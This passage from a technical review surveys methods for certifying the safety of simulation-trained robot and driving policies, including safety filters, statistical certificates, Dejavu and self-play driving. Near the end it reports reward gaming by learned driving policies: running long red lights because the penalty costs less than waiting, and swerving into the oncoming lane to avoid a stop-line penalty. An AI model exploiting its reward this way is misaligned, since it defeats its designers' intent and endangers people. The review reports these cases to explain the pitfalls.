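where s′ is the next state, a′ the next action, and g(s) can be minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that it reaches zero on contact. Training raises γ from 0.8 towards 1, at which point Q becomes the largest value of g on the rest of the run. If the robot is 0.5 metres from a table and the safest continuation passes within 0.2 metres of it, Q is max(−0.5, −0.2) = −0.2. With a threshold of −0.10, the backup policy takes over when the predicted clearance falls below 10 centimetres.

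Earlier learned filters estimated the probability of a collision, which a network can learn only from actual collisions. The new filter estimates a distance instead, so it can also learn from near misses. Across five settings, it reduced safety violations during the second stage of training by 4% to 77% compared with earlier methods.

The first stage, called Sim, trains both policies in 500 rooms with randomly arranged furniture. The backup policy chooses many of the early actions, and the filter comes into use gradually as its critic improves. Each run draws a random vector that gives the robot a style, such as passing an obstacle on the left or right.

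The second stage, the Lab, is like a test track for cars. It keeps the networks fixed and adjusts only the probability of each style, with the filter always on. In the robot experiment, the Lab was another simulation, with 1,000 rooms based on realistic floor plans. Hsu and colleagues say the method needs at least a few hundred training environments to give a useful guarantee, which is more than a university can easily build.

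### What the guarantee covers

Success in the Lab rooms could partly reflect styles that happen to suit those rooms. A result from statistical learning theory, the PAC-Bayes bound, limits how much. With a confidence of 1 − δ,

success in new rooms ≥ success in Lab rooms − √( (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

where N is the number of Lab rooms and KL measures how far Lab training moved the distribution of styles from the one used in Sim. With 1,000 rooms and δ = 0.01, the subtraction is 6.6 percentage points even if training changed nothing, and 9.7 points if KL is 10. With 100 rooms it is at least 19.5 points. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this bound.

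They then tested a Ghost Spirit, a four-legged robot, three times in each of ten places in a Princeton University building. A run counted as safe if the robot hit nothing, and as a success if it also reached the goal.

| Method | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated rooms | Success on the robot | Guaranteed safety | Safety on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 86.7% |
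| Same bound, no backup policy | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Earlier filter that estimates collision risk | None | 71.2% | 66.7% | None | 66.7% |

The robot hit something in 4 of its 30 runs, compared with 10 for the earlier filter and 17 without a backup policy. This is a clear improvement, but the guarantee would permit collisions in up to 29% of runs, and the data don't quite confirm that the true rate is within that limit. If the runs are independent, 4 collisions in 30 are compatible with a true rate between 4% and 31%.

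The bound also assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. It therefore accounts for moving from known rooms to unknown ones, but not for the simulator's own errors. Hsu and colleagues tried to keep those errors small by measuring the real robot's dynamics and using realistic images. They believe the guarantee is still useful if the distributions differ slightly, but the theorem doesn't measure how much it would weaken.

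A more cautious filter was not always better. In the simulated version of these rooms, the success rate was 67.8% with a threshold of −0.05, 78.6% with −0.10 and 76.2% with −0.15. In one run with the strictest setting, the backup policy steered the robot away from its goal and into a tight space by a wall, and the robot couldn't get out. In one cluttered real room, the filter intervened so persistently that the robot failed to reach the goal in all three runs. The robot got through that room when the researchers relaxed the threshold.

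### SafeLoop: going back to a safe position

Stopping or swerving suits a robot that moves through a room, but a robot arm about to knock over a cup may do better to retrace its movement and try again. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this without changing the robot's *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

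A risk predictor takes the last three camera frames, the joint positions and the proposed action. It outputs the probability of a hazard in the near future and the time until it happens, separately for hazards to the robot, such as collisions, and to objects, such as drops. About once a second, a small decision network chooses whether to continue, save the current position as a safe point, or move back to a saved one. Before the robot moves back, the program plans a path and checks it for collisions. The model then chooses its next movements again, partly at random, so it may avoid the hazard this time.

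Lou and colleagues trained the decision network in simulation and used it unchanged on a real two-armed robot. They retrained only the risk predictor, using labelled images from the real robot. The tasks were folding a cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs each. SafeLoop cut hazards by about 78% on average without reducing task success. The decision network could transfer easily because it uses joint positions, risk estimates and a few simple facts about the run instead of images, and these inputs look much the same in simulation and reality.

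They also compared several responses to danger in simulation, with 24 tasks and 16 runs of each.

| Response to danger | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard to the robot | Runs with a hazard to an object | Hazards per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% | 1.21 |
| Choose a new action on the spot | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% | 0.53 |
| Move back, with fixed risk thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 0.25 |
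| Move back, with learned decisions | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.22 |

When an arm is already wedged against something, moving back frees it, but choosing a new action often doesn't help. A version that stopped at the first sign of danger almost never completed a task.

SafeLoop is better suited to occasional slips than to the systematic errors that a wrong simulator produces. A policy that has learned to brake too late will brake too late again on a second approach. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic failures may repeat and that moving the arm back can't mend a broken glass. Their "safe" points are positions that the predictor rates as low-risk, with no formal guarantee. The predictor also needs labelled examples of each new kind of hazard. The decision network acts only about once a second, so it could miss a hazard that develops faster.

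### A softer gripper

Some protections, such as a springy gripper, work without any prediction. Suppose a policy lowers a gripper to the table's height in the simulator, but the real table is 6 millimetres higher. If the arm and gripper together have a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre, they press on the table with a force of 120 newtons, about the weight of a 12-kilogram object. A springy gripper that lowers the combined stiffness to 1 newton per millimetre reduces the force to 6 newtons.

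Hughes (2026) tested this idea in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*. The policy learned to pick up objects in a simulator with a rigid gripper, and the compliant gripper was used only on the real robot. With the table 6 millimetres too high, the rigid gripper triggered a safety stop in 53.3% of trials and the compliant one in 16.7%. The robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials with the rigid gripper and 63.3% with the compliant one. These percentages are consistent with 30 trials for each gripper, which would mean 16 safety stops with the rigid gripper and 5 with the compliant one.

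The gripper gives way as soon as it touches the table, so a slow sensor or a wrong model can't delay it. Its softness also makes the real robot less like the simulated one, but the policy worked better because small errors in position no longer produced large forces. The engineers still have to know roughly how large the errors will be, since a spring with 10 millimetres of travel offers little protection against a table that is 5 centimetres too high. Softness also doesn't help with hazards that don't involve contact forces, such as driving off an edge.

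### Choosing the next trial cautiously

Filters and soft grippers limit the damage from a wrong policy but don't correct it. Correcting it takes data from the real system, which also has to be collected safely. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) therefore prepares a large collection of policies in simulation and chooses among them on the real robot. For a robot that hits a hockey puck, the collection holds one policy for each place the puck might end up. Each policy's safety score is its worst result across many simulated conditions, such as different levels of friction.

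SafeAPT uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict each policy's safety score on the real robot. The model starts from the simulated score and corrects its predictions after every trial. For each policy, it gives a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. SafeAPT rules out every policy for which μ − κσ is below the safety limit, where κ sets the degree of caution, then picks the remaining policy with the largest expected improvement in reward.

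Suppose the braking vehicle's policies differ in how far from the wall they start braking, and the safety score is the distance left after stopping, with a limit of zero. The simulator predicts that the vehicle stops within 25 metres, so braking at 40 metres scores 15 and braking at 36 metres scores 11. With σ = 6 and κ = 2, the cautious estimates, which subtract κσ from these scores, are 3 and −1, so only the 40-metre policy may run. The real vehicle needs 33.3 metres and stops 6.7 metres from the wall, 8.3 less than predicted. The model applies the same correction to similar policies, and σ falls for them. If it falls to 1, the cautious estimate for braking at 36 metres is 11 − 8.3 − 2 = 0.7, so that policy may run next. Braking at 34 metres gets −1.3 and is still not allowed.

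The first trial is the riskiest, because its safety depends entirely on the simulated scores and the initial uncertainty. With an initial σ of 2, the cautious estimate for braking at 30 metres would have been 1, and a vehicle that tried it would have hit the wall at 6.3 m/s. Kaushik and colleagues also assume that the real conditions lie within a known range and that the robot can calculate a safety score for each run. In their experiments, SafeAPT found good policies in less than a minute of real interaction and violated the safety limit less than three other methods did, but it didn't rule out violations.

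*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) adapts a single policy instead of choosing from a collection. The method estimates the real system's properties from data and adjusts how much risk the policy takes during deployment. The policy can then be less cautious than one trained for the worst case, provided the estimate is good before the policy takes more risk.

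### Learning with a safe policy in reserve

A robot can also keep learning by trial and error on the real system if a safer policy is ready to take over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* uses a recovery policy that takes control when the learner is about to get into danger and hands control back once the danger has passed. In simulation, this reduced falls by 48.6% on average compared with other methods. With the same setup on a real four-legged robot, the learner developed a gait that was 34% more energy-efficient.

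Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, turn this idea into a guarantee for the cost budget. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, the *prior*, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action of the learner, the program checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic future cost < d

where d is the budget and t the current step. The future cost is an estimate of what the run would still cost if the robot took the learner's action now and then followed the prior. It includes a penalty wherever the program's model of the real system is uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior chooses the action instead.

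For example, suppose the budget is 25, the cost so far is 15 and γᵗ is 0.9. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 8 brings the total to 22.2, so the learner can take it. An action with a pessimistic future cost of 12 would bring the total to 25.8, which is over budget, so the prior would take over. The learner can therefore take risks that the prior would avoid, as long as the prior could still finish the run within the budget.

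Between real runs, the learner practises in a model fitted to the real data. A practice run ends where the prior would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from there, so it has a reason to keep control only where it can beat that estimate. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This leads it to collect useful data, which makes the cost estimates less pessimistic and allows bolder driving later.

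Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, acting 60 times a second. The prior came from a simulator based on simple physics. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept the average measured cost within the budget throughout training. It also met the constraint on all five simulated tasks with changed dynamics.

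The proof requires a prior that is safe under every dynamics the engineers consider possible. If they know that the real brakes deliver between 5 and 11 m/s², a prior that brakes 40 metres from the wall is safe, and the learner can move the braking point towards 33.3 metres as data show that the brakes deliver 6. If the real brakes deliver only 4.5, the car hits the wall even under the prior, so the guarantee fails before any learning begins. The proof also assumes known limits on how abruptly the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a model whose uncertainty estimate always covers its real error. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in their experiments, but all the networks can share an error, as a group of simulators can.

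Pessimistic training, such as SPiDR by As and colleagues, can produce a prior, but the prior's safety depends on the training's assumptions. Tangri and Calliess's statistical test also needs a safe policy to start with, but it lets engineers establish that policy's safety from its runs on the real system.

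## How can a simulation-trained policy be shown to be safe before it takes over?

Before a new policy takes over, engineers usually run it many times in simulation and a few times on the real machine. After 3,000 simulated runs without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident that the policy violates its constraint in less than 0.1% of simulated runs. Ten real runs without a violation only show, with the same confidence, that the violation rate on the real machine is below 26%.

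### What clean trials prove

Let q be the probability that a run contains a violation. If the runs are independent, n runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. A policy that violates its constraint in 30% of runs gets through ten runs cleanly only 2.8% of the time, so ten clean runs are strong evidence against a rate that high. The 95% limit is the rate at which the probability of n clean runs falls to 5%:

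(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten runs, q = 1 − 0.741, or 25.9%. For 3,000 runs, q is 0.0998%. When n is large, the limit q is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the general rule for tests with failures. If k of n runs contain a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is the highest rate at which there is at least a 5% probability that k or fewer of n runs contain one.

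| Runs | Limit with no violations | Limit with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

Ten real runs are still worth doing, because they expose large errors. The vehicle that learned to brake at 25 metres would pass all 3,000 simulated runs and then hit the wall in its first real one. A policy that fails in half of its real runs has a 0.1% chance of passing all ten, but one that fails in 1% of its runs has a 90% chance. Doing 3,000 runs in the real world would take 250 hours if each took five minutes, including the reset.

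The simulated limit carries over to the real machine only if the simulator exactly reproduces the real dynamics and range of conditions. Vincent and colleagues assume such a match but say it is never exact in practice.

The formula also assumes that the engineer chose the policy and the number of runs in advance. Suppose twenty policies all fail in 30% of runs, and an engineer tests each one ten times and keeps the best. There is a 44% chance that at least one has a clean record, and its limit of 26% would be wrong. To keep 95% confidence after choosing among twenty policies, each policy's own limit has to hold with 99.74% confidence, which is 0.95^(1/20). A limit of 0.1% then takes almost 6,000 clean runs per policy instead of 3,000.

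Testing until the result looks good causes a similar error. An engineer who keeps testing a policy until it completes ten clean runs in a row will eventually get them, even if the policy fails 30% of the time. At that failure rate, it takes about 115 runs on average.

### Training and checking in turn

*Statistical model checking* runs a system on randomly drawn scenarios and uses the results to limit the probability that it breaks a rule. *SMC-ES* (2026) alternates this kind of check with training, so that each failure becomes training material. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, extend the method so that it also enlarges the region of starting states in which the policy is safe. A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Their program works as follows:

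1. It computes a small starting region from a linear model of the machine. A simple controller is provably safe there, as long as the linear model is right.
2. It trains a neural network on a set of scenarios from this region. It makes many copies of the network with slightly altered weights, runs them all, and moves the weights towards the copies that did best.
3. Once the policy is safe in every training scenario, the program tests it on new random ones.
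4. If the policy fails in any of these, the program adds those scenarios to the training set and returns to step 2.
5. If the policy passes, the program enlarges the region along one axis and starts again from step 2. If it can't find a policy that passes in the larger region, it goes back to the last one that did and tries another axis.

Passing the check shows, with 99% confidence, that a policy violates a constraint or earns less than a stated minimum reward in at most 1% of scenarios. This takes at least 459 clean runs, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 1%. The 1% chance of error applies to a single check. Training can involve many checks before a policy passes, so the overall chance of accepting a bad policy can be higher unless the program divides the 1% among them.

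Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor whose policy sets the thrust of each rotor. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provably safe one for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's state has 4 dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12, so if the ratios refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average.

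In the enlarged regions, a Lagrangian version of SAC violated the constraints in 7% of the cart's scenarios and 54% of the quadrotor's. But the new method needed far more computing to train the quadrotor policy, taking 14.3 hours on 1,000 processor cores, compared with about 10 hours on one core for SAC.

### The hardware trials and the limits of the certificate

Curcio and colleagues then ran their policies on a real cart and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. They had trained each policy in two versions, one with random errors in its sensor readings and actions and one without. The cart started 10, 20 or 28 centimetres from its target. In still air, the version trained without errors took 14 to 19 seconds to settle. The version trained with errors took 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, and the fan hardly slowed it. On the quadrotor, the version trained with errors followed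 its route most closely, and the provably safe linear controller failed when the fan was on.

Both versions had passed the same kind of check, so the certificate didn't predict the large difference in how quickly the real cart settled. The hardware results are settling times, completion times and tracking errors. They are encouraging about transfer, but they don't show how often the real machines would violate a constraint.

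Curcio and colleagues also suggest measuring a policy's readiness by the size of its verified region. Policies from the first stage of training had small regions and did worse than the final ones. The first-stage cart policy trained without added errors couldn't balance the real pole, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its route in a detailed simulator. But the final policies had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, which could explain the improvement, so the region's size may not be a reliable measure for other machines.

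The certificate covers only scenarios drawn at random from the simulated region, with the simulated disturbances, over a limited time. It doesn't cover the fan, which the simulator didn't include. Even within the simulation, it permits violations in up to 1% of scenarios, which could mean one violation a day for a drone that makes 100 flights a day.

### Assuming a gap, or measuring it

Engineers can extend a simulated result to the real machine by adding an allowance for the simulator's error. Vincent and colleagues assume that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, so they add α to the upper limit on the simulated failure rate. With 3,000 simulated runs without a failure and an α of 2 percentage points, the limit on the real failure rate is 2.1%. They tested this rule on a simulated four-legged robot by changing how much its starting state varied. The limits held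 as often as guaranteed whenever the true gap was no larger than α.

Almost all of that 2.1% is the assumed 2 points, though, so a million more simulated runs wouldn't reduce it below 2%. Engineers also can't tell from simulated runs whether 2 points is enough. The gap bound for expected cost has the same drawback, since engineers need real data to calculate it. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) instead estimates the gap from data, with a stated confidence, as a function of the system's state and the controller's command.

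Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the gap with paired trials. Their method, SureSim, recreates each real trial in simulation with the same object in the same position. It then calculates

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of a large set of simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it succeeds 57 times in simulation (95%) and 51 times in reality (85%). The 60 trials were evidently easier than average, because the simulated robot did better in them than in the full set. SureSim subtracts the 10-point gap between the paired results from 90% and estimates the real success rate as 80%. Using the real trials alone would give 85%.

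The estimate is more precise than one from real trials alone only if the simulator predicts which real trials will go well. If real and simulated scores have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that variance, so the correction is less noisy than the real scores only when ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 and used 60 pairs in each analysis.

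| Policy | Correlation | 2(1 − ρ) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to move a tomato | 0.72 | 0.56 | More than 25% |
| General robot model, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.82 | More than 20% |
| General robot model, three starting positions | −0.05 | 2.10 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 additional simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval by 14.4%, from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulation wouldn't have narrowed it much further, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. To raise the correlation, the researchers used the same random numbers in both halves of a pair and averaged each simulated result over slightly different starting positions.

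SureSim is less useful for rare violations. If the robot and the simulator agree in all 60 pairs and neither shows a violation, they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of trials. The real violation rate could therefore be that high even if the simulated rate is zero. Running 60 real trials without a violation gives the same limit with no simulation.

### Betting on real outcomes

Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, need neither paired trials nor an assumed gap. Their program considers every possible value μ of the real violation rate and tries to win money by betting against each one. Each bet starts with a wealth of 1. After a real trial with outcome y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the program multiplies the wealth by

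1 + λ(y − μ)

where λ is the stake, chosen before the trial. If μ is the true rate, the average of y − μ is zero, so every bet is fair and the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. When it does reach 20, the program rules out that value of μ. The certificate is the range of values that remain, and it holds with 95% confidence. The engineer can look at it after every trial and stop at any time without making it invalid.

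The simulators help only to set the stakes. The program starts with many simulators, each of which predicts an average outcome and a variance. It combines their predictions into an overall average m and variance v, and sets the stake to

λ = κ(m − μ) / (v + (m − μ)²)

where κ, at most 1, controls how aggressively it bets. A further limit on λ prevents it from losing everything in one trial. After each real outcome, the program gives more weight to the simulators whose predictions fit it best.

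Suppose μ is 30% and the simulators predict a violation rate of 5%, which has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With κ = 0.5, the stake is −1.14. Each clean trial multiplies the wealth by 1.34, and a violation would cut it to about a fifth of its value. The program can rule out a rate of 30% after 11 clean trials. If the simulators had predicted 25% and kept the same weights, the stake would be only −0.13 and ruling out 30% would take 78 clean trials. Bad simulators therefore increase the number of real trials needed, but they don't make the certificate false, because only real outcomes change the wealth.

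Chen and Weng compared their certificates with those of nine other methods on artificial data and on tests of a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. Their certificates were 51.6% narrower on average, with a margin of 16 percentage points. The improvement was smaller with fewer trials, at 10% with up to 10 trials, 32% with up to 30 and 37% with up to 50.

Most of the "simulators" in these comparisons were only probability distributions with different averages and variances. The humanoid test also used three versions of a physics simulator, and these did about as well overall as far larger sets of artificial distributions. So much of the improvement comes from starting with a wide range of guesses and quickly dropping the bad ones, rather than from realistic physics.

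Even perfect simulators can't reduce the minimum number of clean real trials needed to rule out a given violation rate. The largest permitted stake against a rate μ is −1/(1 − μ), which multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − μ) after each clean trial. After n clean trials, the wealth is at most 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ, which reaches 20 exactly when (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 0.05. This method therefore can't rule out a violation rate of 25% with ten clean real trials. Better bets help more with measures that vary from trial to trial, such as tracking error.

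### Dejavu: testing a new policy on old runs

All the tests with real trials so far require running the new policy on the real machine, where it could do harm. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, avoids this by estimating the cost of the new policy (the candidate) from real runs of a safe policy already in use (the baseline).

The method requires the baseline to choose its actions partly at random. Suppose a vehicle must either brake or coast at each of two steps. The baseline coasts with probability 0.2 each time, and the candidate would coast with probability 0.3. A step where the baseline coasts gets a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, because the candidate is more likely to coast. A step where it brakes gets a weight of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The weight of the whole run is the product of the two step weights.

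| Actions | Share of baseline's runs | Weight | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake, brake | 64% | 0.766 | 49% |
| Brake, coast | 16% | 1.313 | 21% |
| Coast, brake | 16% | 1.313 | 21% |
| Coast, coast | 4% | 2.25 | 9% |

The last column shows how often the candidate would choose each pair of actions. Suppose that, unknown to the engineers, the real vehicle ends up too close to the wall, at a cost of 1, in half of the runs in which it coasts twice. In 1,000 real runs, the baseline would coast twice about 40 times and incur the cost about 20 times. Weighted by 2.25, these costs add up to 45, so the estimate for the candidate is 0.045 per run. This matches its true expected cost, 0.09 × 0.5. The estimate doesn't depend on the simulated brakes, because every cost in it comes from a real run.

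For longer runs, Dejavu multiplies the cost at each step by the product of the weights up to that step. The complete test works as follows:

1. Engineers train the candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline. A penalty keeps the candidate's action probabilities close to the baseline's. They then freeze it.
2. They collect real runs of the baseline and calculate the candidate's weighted cost for each one.
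3. The program uses the betting method to turn these costs into an upper limit on the candidate's expected cost. It adds a small amount for costs that might come after the end of the recorded runs.
4. If the result is within the cost budget, the candidate becomes the new baseline. Otherwise, the engineers collect more runs, up to a maximum, or reject it.

The simulator affects how many good candidates the engineers find and how much real data the test needs, but it isn't part of the proof of safety. A candidate needs a margin below the budget to pass. In one of the benchmarks, the budget is 5 and the weighted cost of a single run can be as high as 272, so it takes many runs to estimate the average reliably. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, a candidate with a true cost of 2 needs at least 700 runs on average to pass the first test. With a true cost of 4, it needs at least 2,100, about twice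 the maximum number of runs in their experiments. Training that uses up the whole budget in simulation therefore tends to produce candidates that can't pass.

### An error allowance for all future updates

Each test has a small chance of passing an unsafe policy. If that chance were 5% and a company tested twenty unsafe candidates on separate data, the probability that at least one would pass would be 64%. Dejavu therefore limits the total chance of such an error over the policy's whole lifetime, to 7.5% in the experiments, and divides it among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. These shares add up to 1, so the total never exceeds 7.5%, however many tests are run. A further 2.5% covers the chance that the first baseline was unsafe, which brings the total to 10%.

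The program releases a new share each time a new baseline takes over. The first share is 3.75%. The first candidate gets half of it, 1.875%, and the program keeps the rest for later candidates. If the first candidate fails, the second gets about 0.94%.

When a candidate passes, its error allowance carries over to the next test, which also gets part of a new share. If the first candidate passes, the second test's allowance is therefore 2.7%. This doesn't increase the total risk. If the policy that passed is safe, the test made no error and its allowance is still unused. If the policy is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, so later errors don't add to the chance of failure.

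After Dejavu rejects a candidate, it can test another on the same real runs, provided the engineers don't use those runs or the failed test's result to design the new one. This restriction makes Dejavu harder to combine with calibration. Engineers can't use data from the current baseline to correct the simulator for the next candidate, because that candidate would then depend on its own test data.

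### Results on three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the three benchmarks for which they also tuned SPiDR: the runner with a speed limit, the robot among hazards and the frozen lake. In the second simulator, which stood in for the real system, the runner's motors were 10% to 30% stronger, so it could break the speed limit more easily. They compared four methods and repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds.

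| Method | How it updates the policy | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Learns directly on the "real" system | Often over budget | Highest |
| HCPI | Learns from "real" runs and uses an older safety test | Safe | Barely improved |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation with a penalty for uncertainty | Safe after tuning | Lower than Dejavu |
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation and tests on the baseline's runs | Within its allowance | Highest of the safe methods |

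HCPI also estimates a candidate's cost from the old policy's runs, but its test is more conservative and fixes the amount of data in advance. Both methods used a lot of "real" data. Dejavu needed an average of 9.57 million steps for the runner (53 hours at 50 steps a second), 8.65 million for the robot and 0.80 million for the lake. SPiDR used "real" data only in the trials needed to tune its penalty.

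Twenty seeds are enough to show a clear difference from CPO but not to confirm a failure rate of at most 10%. Even if all 20 runs of a method are safe, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

### What Dejavu's guarantee assumes

A factory with a reliable controller already has the safe baseline that Dejavu needs, but a new kind of robot may not. Testing a first policy by running it on the real machine exposes the machine to whatever the policy does.

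The baseline must also sometimes take every action the candidate might take. If the baseline never coasts twice in a row, its runs provide no data on what happens when a vehicle does. Many conventional controllers always give the same command in the same situation, so engineers would have to add some randomness to them before using Dejavu, and then make sure the randomised versions are still safe.

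In long runs, small differences between the policies compound. If the candidate is 1% more likely than the baseline to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the final weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few runs would then dominate the estimate. Tangri and Calliess therefore assume that no product of weights exceeds about 2.72, and the program cuts off any that do, which makes the candidate look safer than it is.

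They check this assumption with the *retained mass*, the average weight after the cut. It is 1 if nothing is cut, but it was below 1 in all three benchmarks. Their formula also gives the largest cost the test could have missed. The last column of the table applies this formula, assuming the same retained mass at every step.

| Task | Cost budget | Retained mass | Largest cost the test could miss |
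|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a speed limit | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

These are worst cases, in which every cut affects a step with the maximum cost. The separate measurements of the policies' true costs suggest that the actual errors were much smaller, but the formal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these experiments. If the program added the worst-case error to its upper limit, no candidate could pass in the first two tasks, and hardly any could in the third. Keeping the candidate closer to the baseline would bring the retained mass nearer to 1, but each update would then improve the policy less.

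When the weights stay below 2.72, one update can make no event within a recorded run, such as a crash, more than 2.72 times as likely. But these increases can compound over successive updates. If the first baseline has a serious crash once in a million runs, five updates could raise the rate to about one in 6,700. The cost test might not detect this unless the designer gives such a crash a very high cost.

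The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent and, like the gap bound, that the real dynamics stay fixed, so it no longer holds once a vehicle's brakes wear out. Engineers can watch for such changes by measuring a candidate's cost after it takes over, using the real runs they already collect for the next test. Tangri and Calliess drew each seed's "real" dynamics once and kept them fixed, so their experiments don't show how quickly such monitoring would detect a change. They also haven't tried Dejavu on a physical machine, where wear and weather can change the dynamics.

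## What has happened in driving, power grids, fusion and medicine?

Policies trained in simulation have shaped fusion plasmas and steered particle beams on real machines. Published evidence from driving, power grids and medicine is more limited. The best safety figures for self-driving policies come from simulated traffic, learned grid controllers mostly run on simulated grids, and human trials of learned insulin dosing have involved about 15 people each.

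### Driving: 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a driving policy by *self-play*, in which the same neural network controls every road user. Each simulated world contains up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one eight-GPU computer and used no human driving data.

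The policy's reward includes penalties for collisions, which grow with speed, and for leaving the road and running red lights, but there is no cost budget. Each simulated driver has its own random weights for these penalties, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. The researchers also prevented up to 5% of drivers from seeing other vehicles at times, and made up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

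In the final test, the policy drove over 3 million km between incidents on average, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, while US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But for this test, the researchers reduced the random errors in the vehicles' motion, let the policy act more often and set every driver to put safety first. Also, all the other drivers were copies of the same network.

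The policy did worse among unfamiliar traffic. In Waymax, a simulator based on recordings of real roads, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed them and judged that the policy could have avoided five. Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the policy drove less than 4,410 km in total and had an avoidable collision at least once every 880 km or so. This rate probably overstates the risk in ordinary driving, which has fewer difficult encounters. Still, the gap between 880 km and 3 million km shows how much a simulated safety record depends on the other drivers.

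At very low failure rates, simulator errors also start to dominate the results. Some of the maps had gaps in the road less than a millimetre wide, and the program counted a car that touched one as having left the road. The researchers repeatedly watched videos of the remaining incidents, fixed the bugs and trained again.

The researchers also had to limit red lights to 10 seconds in training. Discounting shrinks the reward for reaching a destination the longer the car waits, so at a long enough red light the car can get a higher return by driving through and taking the penalty. With the 10-second limit, this was never true for drivers with a heavy penalty. The policy also waited at longer lights in the benchmarks.

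Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation. They write that nobody can make claims about such policies in the physical world before applying transfer methods to them.

### Taking self-play to a real city

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run one on a real car. So far they have tested the policies only in simulation.

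In the simulator, a driver loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for a collision at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1 chosen for each driver. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points. At 10 m/s, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points in a collision, the value of eight waypoints. A driver with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2, less than it gains at the next waypoint. A collision with another vehicle ends the run only for drivers whose C is at least 0.5. Drivers with a lower C keep going, and the more careful drivers have to learn to avoid them.

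The researchers then tested the policies in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, with C set to 1. Their better policy hit other vehicles about as rarely as Apple's, but it ran far more red lights. They watched recordings of 110 of these violations. About 84% occurred because the two simulators define running a red light differently. The training simulator penalized a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the intersection when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line. The training simulator didn't penalize this because it drew the line only across the correct lane.

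When moved to CARLA, the policies made no meaningful progress unless they had been trained with domain randomisation. During training, Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, and left these values out of the policy's inputs.

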